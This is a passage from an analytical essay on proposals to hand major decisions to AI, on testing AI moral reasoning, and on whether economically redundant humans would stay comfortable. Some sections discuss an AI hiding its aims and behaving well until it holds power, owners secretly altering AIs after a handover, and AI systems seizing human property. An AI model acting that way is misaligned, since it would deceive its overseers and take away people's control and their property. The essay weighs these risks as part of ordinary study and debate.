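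The first gap reflects sharp disagreement between moral theories about large populations. Totalism, the total utilitarian view, favours an enormous population whose lives are only just good if that produces the highest total welfare. Critical-level theories hold that an extra life improves the world only if it is better than some threshold. The best world under a critical-level theory might achieve 1 per cent of the possible value when judged by totalism, and the best world under totalism might be worse than nothing when judged by a critical-level theory. Someone who picks the wrong theory could therefore lose almost all the value that was possible.

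The second gap reflects Adelstein's doubt, which Barnett shares, that people who stayed in charge would use most of their resources to do good. Forethought's *Better Futures* makes a similar argument. It supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and that the future would then be a tenth as good as it could be. Making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. This calculation assumes that the future is likely to be mediocre and gives no evidence for it.

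If Adelstein's guesses were right, they would justify a riskier handover than he wants. If an unguided world under permanent human rule is worth 1, a compromise 10 and a botched handover 0, a handover that could at best produce a compromise breaks even at a 10 per cent chance of success. If it could produce an optimal world worth 100, a 1 per cent chance would be enough. People still have a reason not to rush, because they can wait and may greatly improve the odds in the meantime. The break-even odds are also very sensitive to the guesses. If permanent human rule were worth 5 instead of 1, the handover to a compromise would need a 50 per cent chance.

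It is also unclear how an AI would work out the compromise. Adelstein imagines a parliament of moral theories, with seats in proportion to the views people would hold after ideal reflection. If half would become totalists, totalism would get half the seats. One reader doubted that the necessary facts about people's values exist. He complained that people who told him why he had voted for Brexit were always wrong, and he did not see how even a superintelligence could infer his values from that vote. Another reader thought a superintelligence could. It could certainly ask better questions than those in a referendum, but it would still have to predict what billions of people would believe after reflection they had never done.

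### Six conditions

Adelstein would hand over most critical decisions only to AI that met six conditions:

1. Alignment: there is strong evidence that the AI has no hidden aims. It might have behaved well on important occasions when it could have misbehaved, or researchers might have examined its internal workings and found its motives.
2. Philosophical aptitude: it wants to find moral truths, sometimes disagrees with people, and changes its mind when it meets new evidence.
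3. No lock-in: it does not want to fix its current values permanently.
4. Coherence: its preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
5. Intelligence: it is clever enough for the decisions people give it, and immensely cleverer than people before it takes over most of them.
6. Testing: it has made good decisions where less was at stake, for instance in running a company, and people have then spent a period making the most important decisions in consultation with it.

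One reader found a conflict between the first two conditions. If alignment means sharing human values, an aligned AI would have no reason to adopt a morality that people reject, and people would call an AI that did so misaligned. Adelstein can avoid the contradiction because his alignment condition rules out scheming but does not require the AI to agree with people. But this makes the condition harder to apply. When an AI starts to recommend things that horrify people, it may have learned something about morality or its training may have gone wrong, and its recommendations could be the same either way.

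Applying the conditions also requires a point at which people can decide whether to hand over control. Adelstein expects that even a gradual handover would include some deliberate steps, such as giving AIs control of the legal system. That is probably true of formal powers. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, officials might by then depend so heavily on AI that they could not refuse, and they would be relying on the AI's help to judge whether it met the conditions.

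### Would people lose their say?

Adelstein replies to the charge of disenfranchisement that voters already hand over power to elected representatives, but voters can remove a representative at the next election. In a podcast for Forethought, he and his host Fin Moorhouse discussed letting AIs stand for office, with a "President Claude" as one possibility. An AI that had to win re-election would be much more like a representative, but if voters could still dismiss it, people would have kept control. Adelstein also wants a handover partly so that AI can make decisions most people would reject, and a president who kept doing that would probably lose.

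He also suggests giving political rights to digital minds, which might eventually outnumber people so heavily that they would make nearly every decision. If those minds were conscious, denying them a vote would disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. Giving them rights would fit the liberal tradition of extending rights to excluded groups, but it would not ensure that the new voters were wise or even independent. One reader objected that whoever controlled the technology could create digital minds in bulk and have them vote as instructed.

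Adelstein answered that AIs controlled by a corporation or a state would not be the virtuous AIs he has in mind, and that if a state did make its AIs virtuous, it was unclear what would be wrong with letting them decide. The reader replied that the owners could make the AIs virtuous to win people's trust, then alter them after the handover. This is a serious gap, because none of the six conditions covers who can rewrite the AI afterwards. Elsewhere in the essay, Adelstein suggests as safeguards that an international project might build the AI, or that governments might require AIs from several companies to agree on a plan before acting on it. Requiring agreement would give some protection against one company's private agenda, but AIs trained on much the same data could share the same mistakes.

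His third reply is that good decisions may matter more than who makes them. Few people think that those who know nothing about cancer should have a say in which treatments researchers develop. Even Amodei, who opposes government by AI, wants AI to design cancer drugs. But people agree that cancer treatment should help the patient, whereas much of politics is about what to aim for.

Adelstein adds that even if people lose something important, the gain to vast numbers of digital minds would outweigh that loss. His argument depends on his estimates of how much better AI would do, and on whether those minds would be conscious.

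### Keeping the solar system

Adelstein suggests a compromise to limit what people would lose. People would keep full control of the solar system and a large share of resources, and AI would direct the rest of the universe towards whatever is morally most important. Most people care far more about what happens near Earth than about galaxies nobody could reach for a very long time, so each side would get most of what it wanted. The result would look much like Bales's galaxy, except that people would have agreed to it.

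Hardly anyone would accept torture chambers, even in distant places, and Adelstein concedes that many would be horrified if AI filled the galaxies with huge populations whose lives were barely worth living. An agreement could forbid such things, but the purpose of the handover is to let the AI follow its moral conclusions, and each prohibition would limit its freedom to do so.

The harder problem is enforcement. A treaty between countries usually holds because each can retaliate or find allies. An AI civilisation with the resources of many galaxies would have nothing to fear from the inhabitants of one solar system. In Sparrow's terms, people would run the solar system only as long as the AI let them. Only the AI's good character would make it keep its promise, so the agreement would be least reliable if people had misjudged that character.

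Several AIs with different values might police one another, though they might also agree to divide the solar system among themselves. Developers could instead try to make the AI permanently motivated to respect the agreement. That would probably be the best protection available, but it would also be a small value lock-in, and it would work only if developers already knew how to give an AI a lasting motive.

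Adelstein also thinks that people who disagree about morality could agree to let AI settle the matter, because each side would expect the AI to agree with them. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) points out that some such bargains are possible only while the outcome is uncertain, just as nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it. Once the AI had announced its conclusions, the losing side would have no reason to sign. But at least one side must be wrong about what the AI will conclude, so its consent would be based on a mistake.

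### Judging a better moral thinker

The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, that in recent studies many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times* ethics column. He did not think this showed moral expertise, a term that "presumes a capacity that we don't have tests for".

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, May and researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguished moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its answers are morally acceptable, and it is competent if it reaches them because of morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the "facsimile problem" that follows, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments behind it. Most of the standard test cases are in models' training data, along with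 what philosophers wrote about them. May and his co-authors therefore want new cases in which researchers vary one detail at a time. For example, a competent model's judgment of a lie should change if the lie protects a surprise party, but not if only the day of the week changes.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with lay people and professional philosophers. The models did better than the lay people on standard short cases, but the researchers warned that such tests may overestimate a model's moral reasoning. In a standard case, the relevant facts have usually been picked out already, and noticing them is a large part of good judgment. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers on models' ethical competence and found that most evaluations assume there is a correct moral answer to compare with, even on questions where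 reasonable people disagree.

Better tests could show whether a model reasons as well as a thoughtful person, but Adelstein needs to know whether it reasons better than anyone alive. In a second essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, he gave about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and described two ways to do it.

The first is an "escalating ladder". People can recognise better philosophy than they can write. Most philosophy students, for example, can see that Derek Parfit was very good but couldn't match him. Human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, not on their conclusions, until the AIs were somewhat better than the graders. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on.

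Moorhouse doubted that AIs could evaluate their successors as reliably as this plan requires. Small errors could build up. If each round had a 95 per cent chance of preserving what made the first philosophers' judgment good, and later rounds never repaired a failure, the chance of it surviving 20 rounds would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The people at the bottom of the ladder could not tell whether it had survived. Adelstein suggests running several ladders and trusting the conclusions they agree on. That would catch random errors but not a bias that all the ladders had inherited from their first graders. He also admits that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree.

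The second plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to follow different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One might put more weight on intuition and another on simplicity. People would test the AIs on mathematics, science and forecasting, where they can check the answers, and then trust the ones that did best on moral questions too.

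Judging an AI by its track record would spare people from having to judge its philosophy. Forecasting already provides such a record. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that in July 2026 the best AI systems would score about 31 on one measure, against 36 for top professional forecasters. But an AI could predict every election correctly without any view on who ought to win. Adelstein acknowledges that reaching the right moral answers may depend on starting with the right intuitions, and success at forecasting might not reveal whether an AI had them.

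More optimistically, moral understanding may come with general ability. In *Dialogue*, the researcher known as davidad proposed that between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, leading models came to grasp what it means to be good, whereas earlier ones had only mirrored human values. He accepts that an AI could in principle be a brilliant strategist with no moral ability, but thinks that in practice the most efficient way to become a brilliant strategist involves learning nearly all human concepts. If he is right, Shulman's scoreboard might be a fair guide to moral understanding, though people would still need to find out whether the AI acted on that understanding.

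Moorhouse and Adelstein also discussed a problem that could make both plans fail. People who train an AI to reason about morality will tend to correct it when it reaches a bizarre conclusion. This is often right, since such conclusions can be a sign of bad reasoning. But Adelstein expects the moral truth to look bizarre too, so the same corrections could remove any real discoveries and leave an AI that just affirms its trainers' opinions. To avoid this, the trainers would have to let some repugnant conclusions stand without knowing which were correct.

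### How far current models meet the conditions

Adelstein himself says that current models fail the coherence condition because their preferences are neither consistent nor stable. May and his co-authors cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* likewise argues that agents built on language models lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment. Researchers can at least measure this inconsistency by asking the same question in many forms. Developers may well fix it, but even a perfectly consistent model could have bad values.

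Models partly meet the condition of philosophical aptitude. Adelstein rates their answers above those of most undergraduates and below those of doctoral students. The philosopher William MacAskill told Wiblin in February 2026 that he found ChatGPT extremely useful for analytic philosophy. People can keep checking progress until models reason about as well as the best philosophers. After that, people would have to rely on something like the ladder. Intelligence is easier to judge where answers can be right or wrong, but many of the decisions in question, such as how to divide up a galaxy, have no answer that people could look up.

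Adelstein reports that models express more concern about lock-in than most people do when asked about it. This is mildly encouraging, but a model gives up nothing by expressing concern. A better test would be whether an AI with real power gave some of it up when it could have entrenched itself, but people could run that test only after giving the AI that power.

Nobody yet knows how to verify alignment to the standard that a handover would need. Good behaviour would not be proof, because an AI with hidden aims would also have strong reason to behave well until it was in charge. Adelstein expects people to find out whether AI is aligned fairly soon after they build advanced systems, and says that in 500 years they will either know or be dead. But people would need to know before they handed over control, so meeting the condition depends on progress in reading an AI's motives from its internal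 workings.

Testing is the condition people know best how to apply, since a company can give an AI more responsibility and watch what happens. Testing would expose incompetence and some kinds of dishonesty. It is less informative about a competent and patient AI, because a trustworthy AI and a scheming one would both run a company well.

Meeting the conditions would take time that competition might not allow. *Types of handoff to AIs* notes that more powerful AI tends to be harder to oversee, and that competition tempts people to skimp on checks and balances, much as a board hesitates to interfere with a chief executive it considers a genius. Adelstein wants governments to restrict who may build very influential AIs, as they restrict nuclear weapons. A government that insisted on all six conditions would need its rivals to do the same.

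## Would comfort last once people hold no power?

Most of the arguments so far rest on the assumption that people in the redundancy scenario stay comfortable. That prediction has to hold for a very long time, even though nobody would have the power to insist on being kept comfortable.

Optimists argue that people could live very well on a small share of a much larger economy. If output grew a hundredfold, 1 per cent of it would equal everything the world produces today. Property law would protect what people own, governments would pay pensions to those who own nothing, and AI systems that wished people well would not begrudge them their share. Pessimists answer that somebody has to keep choosing to uphold these protections. A government or firm that no longer needs people can stop paying them, and people who neither work nor fight might have no way to make it start again.

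### Wages when machines can do everything

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, modelled an economy in which computers can do every kind of useful work if they have enough computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. He allowed that people might prefer a human therapist, but thought enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch.

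Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Restrepo's examples include producing energy and feeding people. Other work, such as hospitality or the arts, is supplementary, and the economy can grow without more of it. Machines end up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, because an essential task that only people could do would hold back the rest of the economy. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only while their wages are too low to justify using compute to replace them.

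In the simplest version of the model, where all work is a bottleneck, total output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate all human work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Workers earn the value of the compute they save, so total wages are A × H and labour's share of income is H ÷ (Q + H). Suppose H is 100. Workers receive half of all income when Q is also 100, 10 per cent when Q is 900, and 1 per cent when Q is 9,900. Their wages are the same in all three cases, so the owners of compute receive all the growth.

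Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. If replicating a person's work took as much computation as the brain uses, computing capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match the work of eight billion people. It would have to grow less if AI worked more efficiently than a brain.

Restrepo argues that total wages need not fall below their old level. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least that much in total. Some workers could still lose a great deal when a machine learned the last task that only they could do. The argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, and it would fail if the zone needed land or energy for which the machine economy would pay more.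 Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of both, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reached a gloomier result for full automation. They divide work into tasks of varying complexity and describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If there are always enough tasks too complex to automate, wages may rise forever. If human ability has a ceiling and machines reach it, wages collapse, and they may start falling sooner if automation releases workers faster than new capital can employ them. This result may differ from Restrepo's partly because he compares wages with those in an economy without AI, while a collapse could begin from a peak that wages reached during automation. Scarce resources matter in both models, and Korinek and Suh found that bottlenecks in resources in fixed supply may worsen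 the fall in wages.

People might also keep an income because buyers want a person to do the work. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives the example of a concert, where human performers are part of the product however well a robot can play. Enough demand of this kind could stop labour's share of income from falling to zero. It would do less for people's bargaining power, because the economy can keep running when workers such as musicians go on strike.

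None of this is visible in the economy as a whole yet. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as fairly muted. In the most extreme of their three scenarios for 2030, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs are 34 per cent higher, largely because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. They don't assign a probability to any scenario.

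Workers can also gain when labour's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimated that the falling share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in real American wages between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output by more than it cut workers' share of it. But production still required workers in that period, so the estimate is little evidence of what happens once it doesn't.

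### Getting richer while owning less

If most income goes to the owners of capital, people's comfort depends on how much capital they own. In a hypothetical example, people and AI-run firms each start with half of all capital, which earns 20 per cent a year. The firms reinvest everything, but people spend half of their return, so their capital grows by only 10 per cent a year.

| Years | People's capital | Firms' capital | People's share |
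|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 30% |
| 20 | 6.7 | 38 | 15% |
| 50 | 117 | 9,100 | 1% |

After 20 years people are 6.7 times richer but own about 15 per cent of the capital. After 50 years they are 117 times richer and own about 1 per cent. By then their living standards would be much higher, since they could buy far more of anything a factory can produce. But the firms could outbid them by more than seventy to one for whatever goes to the highest bidder, which might include farmland, television stations and the loyalty of politicians.

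Owning a small share therefore does not make people poor as long as the law holds and the things they need are cheap to produce, but it leaves them badly placed if either condition fails. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with Dwarkesh Patel, the Stanford economist Philip Trammell says that natural resources earn about 5 per cent of world income today. He expects that figure to approach 100 per cent if machines eventually fill the world with factories and solar panels. People who had kept their land would then be very well off, while those who had sold it or who rented would be bidding against the firms for space and sunlight.

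A tax could stop people's share of wealth from shrinking. If the government took 5 per cent of the firms' capital each year and invested it on people's behalf, people's wealth and the firms' would both grow by 15 per cent a year, and people would keep their half. If it waited 20 years, a levy of 1.5 per cent would hold people's share at about 15 per cent, but getting back to half would take a much higher levy. So people would find it easiest to secure their position while they still had half the wealth and, presumably, most of the votes.

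Trammell explains why such a gap could keep widening. In the past, the rich could not pull ahead indefinitely just by saving, because a third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands. Extra capital earned less and less, and it raised the wages of the workers who used it. Once robots can swing the hammers, this limit disappears, and whoever saves the most ends up with nearly everything. Trammell was writing about rich and poor people, but the same reasoning applies to firms that nobody draws an income from.

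He also doubts that ordinary people start with close to half. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and in 2022, 42 per cent owned no shares. Poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots. Even people who own shares may miss the best investments, because most people cannot invest in private firms, which now hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, adds that the most profitable assets may be of a kind that does not exist yet, and that owning most of today's capital might even make people slower to switch to them.

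Redistribution would become easier in one way, because governments would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage them to work. But collecting the money would be harder, because investment could shift to low-tax countries faster. Trammell imagines an investor with equal amounts in two countries who, when one raises its tax, puts all new money into the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital after about a decade at a 5 per cent return, but after only a year at 100 per cent. Robot factories could also be built almost anywhere, because they would not need a skilled local workforce.

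### Would AI systems respect human property?

So far the example has assumed that the firms obey the law. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argued that AI systems that owned property would not rob or kill people, because doing so would undermine a property system that was extremely valuable to them. An AI that expected newer models to overtake it would have a particular reason to object if others took property from owners who were no longer useful.

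In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) likewise propose protecting people by giving AI systems legal rights. They expect that AI systems will by default have goals that conflict with human ones, but an AI that can own property and make contracts has something to lose from fighting people.

These arguments hold only if the AI systems believe that robbing people would endanger everyone's property. Assadi discussed the case of British settlers in Tasmania, who respected one another's title deeds while they took the island from its Aboriginal inhabitants. A rule that protected AI property but not human property might be just as stable, especially if AI systems were good at making agreements among themselves. Gains from trade with people would do little to deter them from taking human property, since those gains shrink as people's work loses value.

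Goodwill would protect people better than self-interest, if developers could produce it. One participant in the debate over *On Owning Galaxies* pointed out that an AI that truly had humanity's interests at heart might redistribute all wealth, but that mainstream alignment researchers are not trying to build one. An AI that follows its developer's specification as intended would be more likely to leave existing ownership of property unchanged. People who owned capital would be safe with such an AI, but everyone else would still depend on governments.

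### Governments that live on oil

Governments with enough oil income don't need their people's taxes, and some have treated their people much better than others. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of a little over $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler from the 1970s. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) reports that child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109, and most people there still live in abject poverty while the president's circle keeps the money.

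Eibl and Hertog think fear explains the difference. Oman's rulers faced an organised movement that wanted to overthrow them, and used schools and clinics to draw support away from it. Comparing countries worldwide, Eibl and Hertog found that oil-rich states facing such a movement had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than oil-rich states that faced none. The results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements had no such effect, probably because better hospitals do not satisfy people who want their own country. States without oil wealth did not respond this way either, probably because they could less easily afford both soldiers and schools.

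This finding counts against the simplest form of pessimism, because Oman's rulers looked after their subjects without needing their taxes. But the rulers were generous because the public could threaten them, and in the redundancy scenario, a government with automated police and soldiers would have less to fear.

Norway is the optimists' favourite example. Its oil fund, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, had reached $2.2 trillion by May 2026 (Thorsson, 2026, *Norway raises oil, gas revenue forecast to $78 billion for 2026*). That is nearly $400,000 for every Norwegian. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011), in *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway*, credit the country's long-established democracy, capable civil service and strong labour movement, all in place before production began in 1973. Most voters stood to gain more from public services than from tax cuts, which favour the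 rich, so the money largely went into services.

Norwegians did not become redundant, though. Mehlum and colleagues show that the share of adults in the labour force rose from about 65 per cent in 1970 to 80 per cent in 2006, as subsidised childcare and higher education helped women into jobs. The state also still taxes its people heavily. Statistics Norway's *High and declining surplus* puts non-petroleum taxes at just over 40 per cent of the mainland economy in 2025. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can receive a fortune and share it out, but it does not show whether voters would keep their influence if the state could do without their work.

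Oil states are also an imperfect guide because researchers still dispute how much of their trouble oil caused. Many studies compare an oil state with an equally rich country that has no oil. Eibl and Hertog note that this makes the oil state look worse than it should, because without oil it would probably have been much poorer.

### The intelligence curse

Resource-rich countries tend to do badly, a pattern economists call the resource curse. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) predict that AI will have a similar but worse effect. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect governments and companies to lose their economic reason to invest in people once machines can do nearly every job. Parents may still want human teachers, for example, but the state would no longer gain a productive taxpayer by funding the school.

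They give two reasons to expect this curse to be stronger than the one from oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some incentive to develop the rest of the economy, whereas AI keeps improving. AI can also replace the soldiers and officials an oil state still depends on. They also doubt that the threat of revolt would keep protecting people as it did in Oman, since AI would help a regime spot its opponents early and cheap drones could defeat an uprising.

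Weapons have shifted power between rulers and ruled before. Drago and Laine cite research on bronze, which was so scarce that only a small warrior elite could carry bronze weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and economic inequality fell. Drones may concentrate power as bronze did or spread it as iron did, depending on who can build and control them. Writing about democracy, Trammell thinks people could keep real power without being useful if they could still do enough damage to demand a say, though he admits that arranging this safely would take some imagination. That is an uncomfortable hope, because the same ability could let a few people kill a great many.

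The weakest step in the argument is the inference that people will not be paid because there is no economic reason to pay them. Suppose that, in the example above, keeping everyone comfortable costs a tenth of the firms' original capital each year. Fifty years later, the same amount would be about 0.001 per cent of their capital. Firms might pay that out of slight goodwill or a mild dislike of unrest. Drago and Laine reply that any spending that brings no return is a competitive disadvantage, and that a state paying a universal income could fall behind rivals that did not. That worry is serious if the income is a large share of output, but much less convincing if the share is tiny, unless people expect the income to grow along with the economy.

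When comfort is cheap to provide, whoever pays for it also decides how much people get. A ruler can be generous with little thought, but can just as easily cut support in half. Drago and Laine accept that abundance might keep people materially well off long after they had lost power, but object that people can't rely on any arrangement in which they have no power.

### Pensioners and horses

Rich democracies already pay large sums to people who will never work again. Pensioners depend on these payments, which governments are usually afraid to cut. Since the early 2010s, the British state pension has generally risen each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5 per cent. From 2016 to 2020, the government froze most working-age benefits but kept raising the pension. Neither group's payments depended on how much it produced, but older people vote in greater numbers, and most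 younger voters have parents on a pension and expect to draw one themselves.

This suggests that people who aren't economically useful can keep their incomes for decades if they can vote. But pensioners live among workers who sympathise with them, and the state has to answer to both. Greek pensioners could vote too, but after 2010 their governments repeatedly cut pensions because foreign creditors insisted. Votes protect incomes only when the elected government is free to pay them. If a country's AI firms could leave or withhold their taxes, they might be able to pressure its government as Greece's creditors did.

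Pessimists point to horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and only about 3 million by 1960. Tractors and lorries made a horse's work worth less than its feed and stabling, even though horses were as strong as before. Horses needed land that farmers could put to better use, so Restrepo's guarantee failed for the reason he gives.

The decline of horses is a poor forecast of what would happen to people, because horses owned nothing and had no vote, while people can see the danger coming and pass laws about it. But it does show how average living standards can hide a fall in numbers. Many of the horses alive today are pets or sporting animals, and some live better than a cab horse ever did. Judged only by the comfort of those that remain, the outcome for horses is mixed at worst. People could likewise remain comfortable while their numbers dwindled,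 because whoever paid for their upkeep saw no reason to support more of them. Shiller would welcome such a gentle decline if better minds took their place, but anyone who wants humanity to flourish would be wrong to take reassurance from high living standards.

### Early signs of trouble

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent of revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. They think the intelligence curse will be taking hold when ordinary states start to rely on corporate taxes about as heavily as these two rely on oil.

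Used alone, this measure would raise false alarms, because a government that taxed AI firms to pay its citizens would also get a growing share of its revenue from those firms. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends a tax on AI use that would have this effect. A falling labour share is ambiguous too, as Autor and Kausik's results show.

A better test would be whether people can still win when paying them conflicts with what powerful firms or officials want. It would be a bad sign if a government dropped a popular tax on AI because the firms threatened to move, or if pensions kept growing more slowly than the economy whichever party voters elected. Cutting school funding once schools no longer produced useful workers would suggest that the state already valued people by their output. So would increasingly describing payments as a gift that recipients must earn by good behaviour.

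Two other changes would remove people's remaining leverage. One is an army or police force that can operate without the consent of large numbers of people. The other is capital that reproduces itself, with robots and chip factories building more of their kind with hardly any human workers. Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, an interview with Trammell, discusses how to measure the second. Household income would be a late and unreliable warning. In the example, people's wealth grows by 10 per cent every year, even in the years when they lose the means to defend it.

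## Is a life in which nobody needs you a loss?

Even if the payments never stop and everyone in the comfortable town always lives well, the townspeople might still have lost paid work, the chance to achieve something that makes a difference, and a share in deciding their common future. Only the last of these losses is disempowerment. The other two could happen in a town that kept full control of its AI systems, if it automated every job and left all the research to machines. Jobs might also survive a loss of control, if the AI systems created them to keep people happy.

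Evidence that people are miserable without work is primarily evidence against automating everything. It is evidence against losing control only if people would have kept some of the work for themselves had they stayed in charge.

### What people lose with a job

Many people go on working when they no longer need the money. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, cites studies in the United States and Sweden in which 85 to 89 per cent of lottery winners kept working. In one of the American studies, the average prize was worth $7.2 million in 2026 dollars. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and found that most workers would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary. A fifth would stay even if the income were 120 per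 cent of their salary. These results are less at odds than they seem, because lottery winners who keep working get a salary on top of the prize, whereas Jacobs asked people whether they would give up one income for another.

Losing a job against one's will does more harm than the lost income can explain. Mental health and life satisfaction both fall, and they fall further the longer people are out of work. Chan and colleagues cite a study of Danish plant closures in which workers' risk of death was 79 per cent higher in the year they lost their jobs, and still 11 per cent higher 20 years later, even though Denmark has a generous welfare state. Unemployed people judge their lives as a whole to be worse, but their average day isn't much worse than a worker's. Earlier research described in *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) found that the long-term unemployed feel sadder than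 workers when doing the same things, but spend more of the day on things they enjoy.

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large employer, a textile factory, shut down during the Great Depression. She came to believe that a job supplies five things besides money: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, status, activity, and a sense of being useful to others. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) pooled the studies that had tested her theory. Unemployed people had less of all five than people with jobs, and the five together with income accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in mental health. But retired people lacked the five almost as badly as the unemployed did. Since over 90 per cent of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives, something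 else must make unemployment so much worse than retirement.

Part of the answer is probably shame. Hetschko and colleagues used a German survey to follow people into retirement between 1984 and 2009. When long-term unemployed people retired, their income hardly changed and their daily routine stayed the same, but they became substantially more satisfied with their lives. Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014) puts the gain at about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, roughly twice the increase that newlyweds report. People who retired from a job were no more or less satisfied on average. The obvious difference is that nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers reported that satisfaction returned to its level before the last spell of unemployment, and concluded that lost identity accounts for most of the long-term psychological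 harm. But retirement also ends job applications and rejections, so some of the gain may just be relief.

If much of the harm of not being needed comes from shame, it might hurt far less once nobody is needed. *The Social Norm to Work* compares European countries and finds that long-term unemployment lowers men's well-being more where people believe more strongly that everyone should work. The well-being gap between unemployed and employed men was 0.78 points wider in the country with the strongest norm than in the one with the weakest. The norm made no clear difference for long-term unemployed women. British research also found that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner or neighbours are unemployed too.

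Most people in all these places were still working, so these were far from being societies with no jobs at all. In the Danish study, by contrast, job loss raised mortality more where local unemployment was high. And before everyone was out of work, some people would be out of work while their neighbours still had jobs, which would put them in much the same position as the unemployed today.

### Retirement from birth

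Retirees are a more encouraging comparison. In one study that Chan and colleagues describe, about 70 per cent had little change in well-being when they retired, 25 per cent declined and then recovered, and 5 per cent improved steadily. The study included only people who had lived about eight years into retirement, which may make the results look better than they would for all retirees. Some studies of older people find benefits from an hour or two of volunteering a week, so people may need much less than a full-time job to feel useful.

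Retirement also speeds up cognitive decline, and the 20 to 30 per cent of retirees who feel they were forced to retire do much worse than the rest. Choice seems to matter in other groups too. In one study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst adjusted, worse even than those who had to work but would rather have been at home.

Retirees also have a career behind them, and other people tend to think they have earned their leisure. The long retirement that Moravec imagined would eventually begin at birth, so nobody would have earned it. People might find such a life empty, or they might never think of leisure as something to be earned. Evidence from today's pensioners can't settle this, because they all grew up expecting to work.

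A government could also create jobs for people who wanted them. The Gulf states long gave many of their citizens secure, undemanding public-sector jobs, and across the Arab countries public employees report being happier than private-sector employees. But those jobs also paid better, so it is hard to tell how much of the happiness came from the work.

### Money without an employer

Hardly any participants in guaranteed income trials stop working, so the trials are a less direct test of life without being needed than they might seem. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest American trial, in which the research organisation OpenResearch studied 3,000 people on low incomes, aged between 21 and 40. A randomly chosen 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. The larger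 payment raised average household income by about 40 per cent.

The cash payments lowered the share of recipients in the labour market by 4.1 percentage points, and recipients worked one to two hours less a week. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. The researchers could rule out even small increases in the time recipients gave to childcare, exercise or improving themselves. Recipients were more satisfied in the first year, but the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant by the second year, and had disappeared by the third. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found the same pattern for stress.

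Smaller trials have had better results. In Stockton, California, 131 people received $500 a month for two years and reported less mental distress than a comparison group, according to *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*. *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026) reports lower distress among Black women in Georgia after two years of payments.

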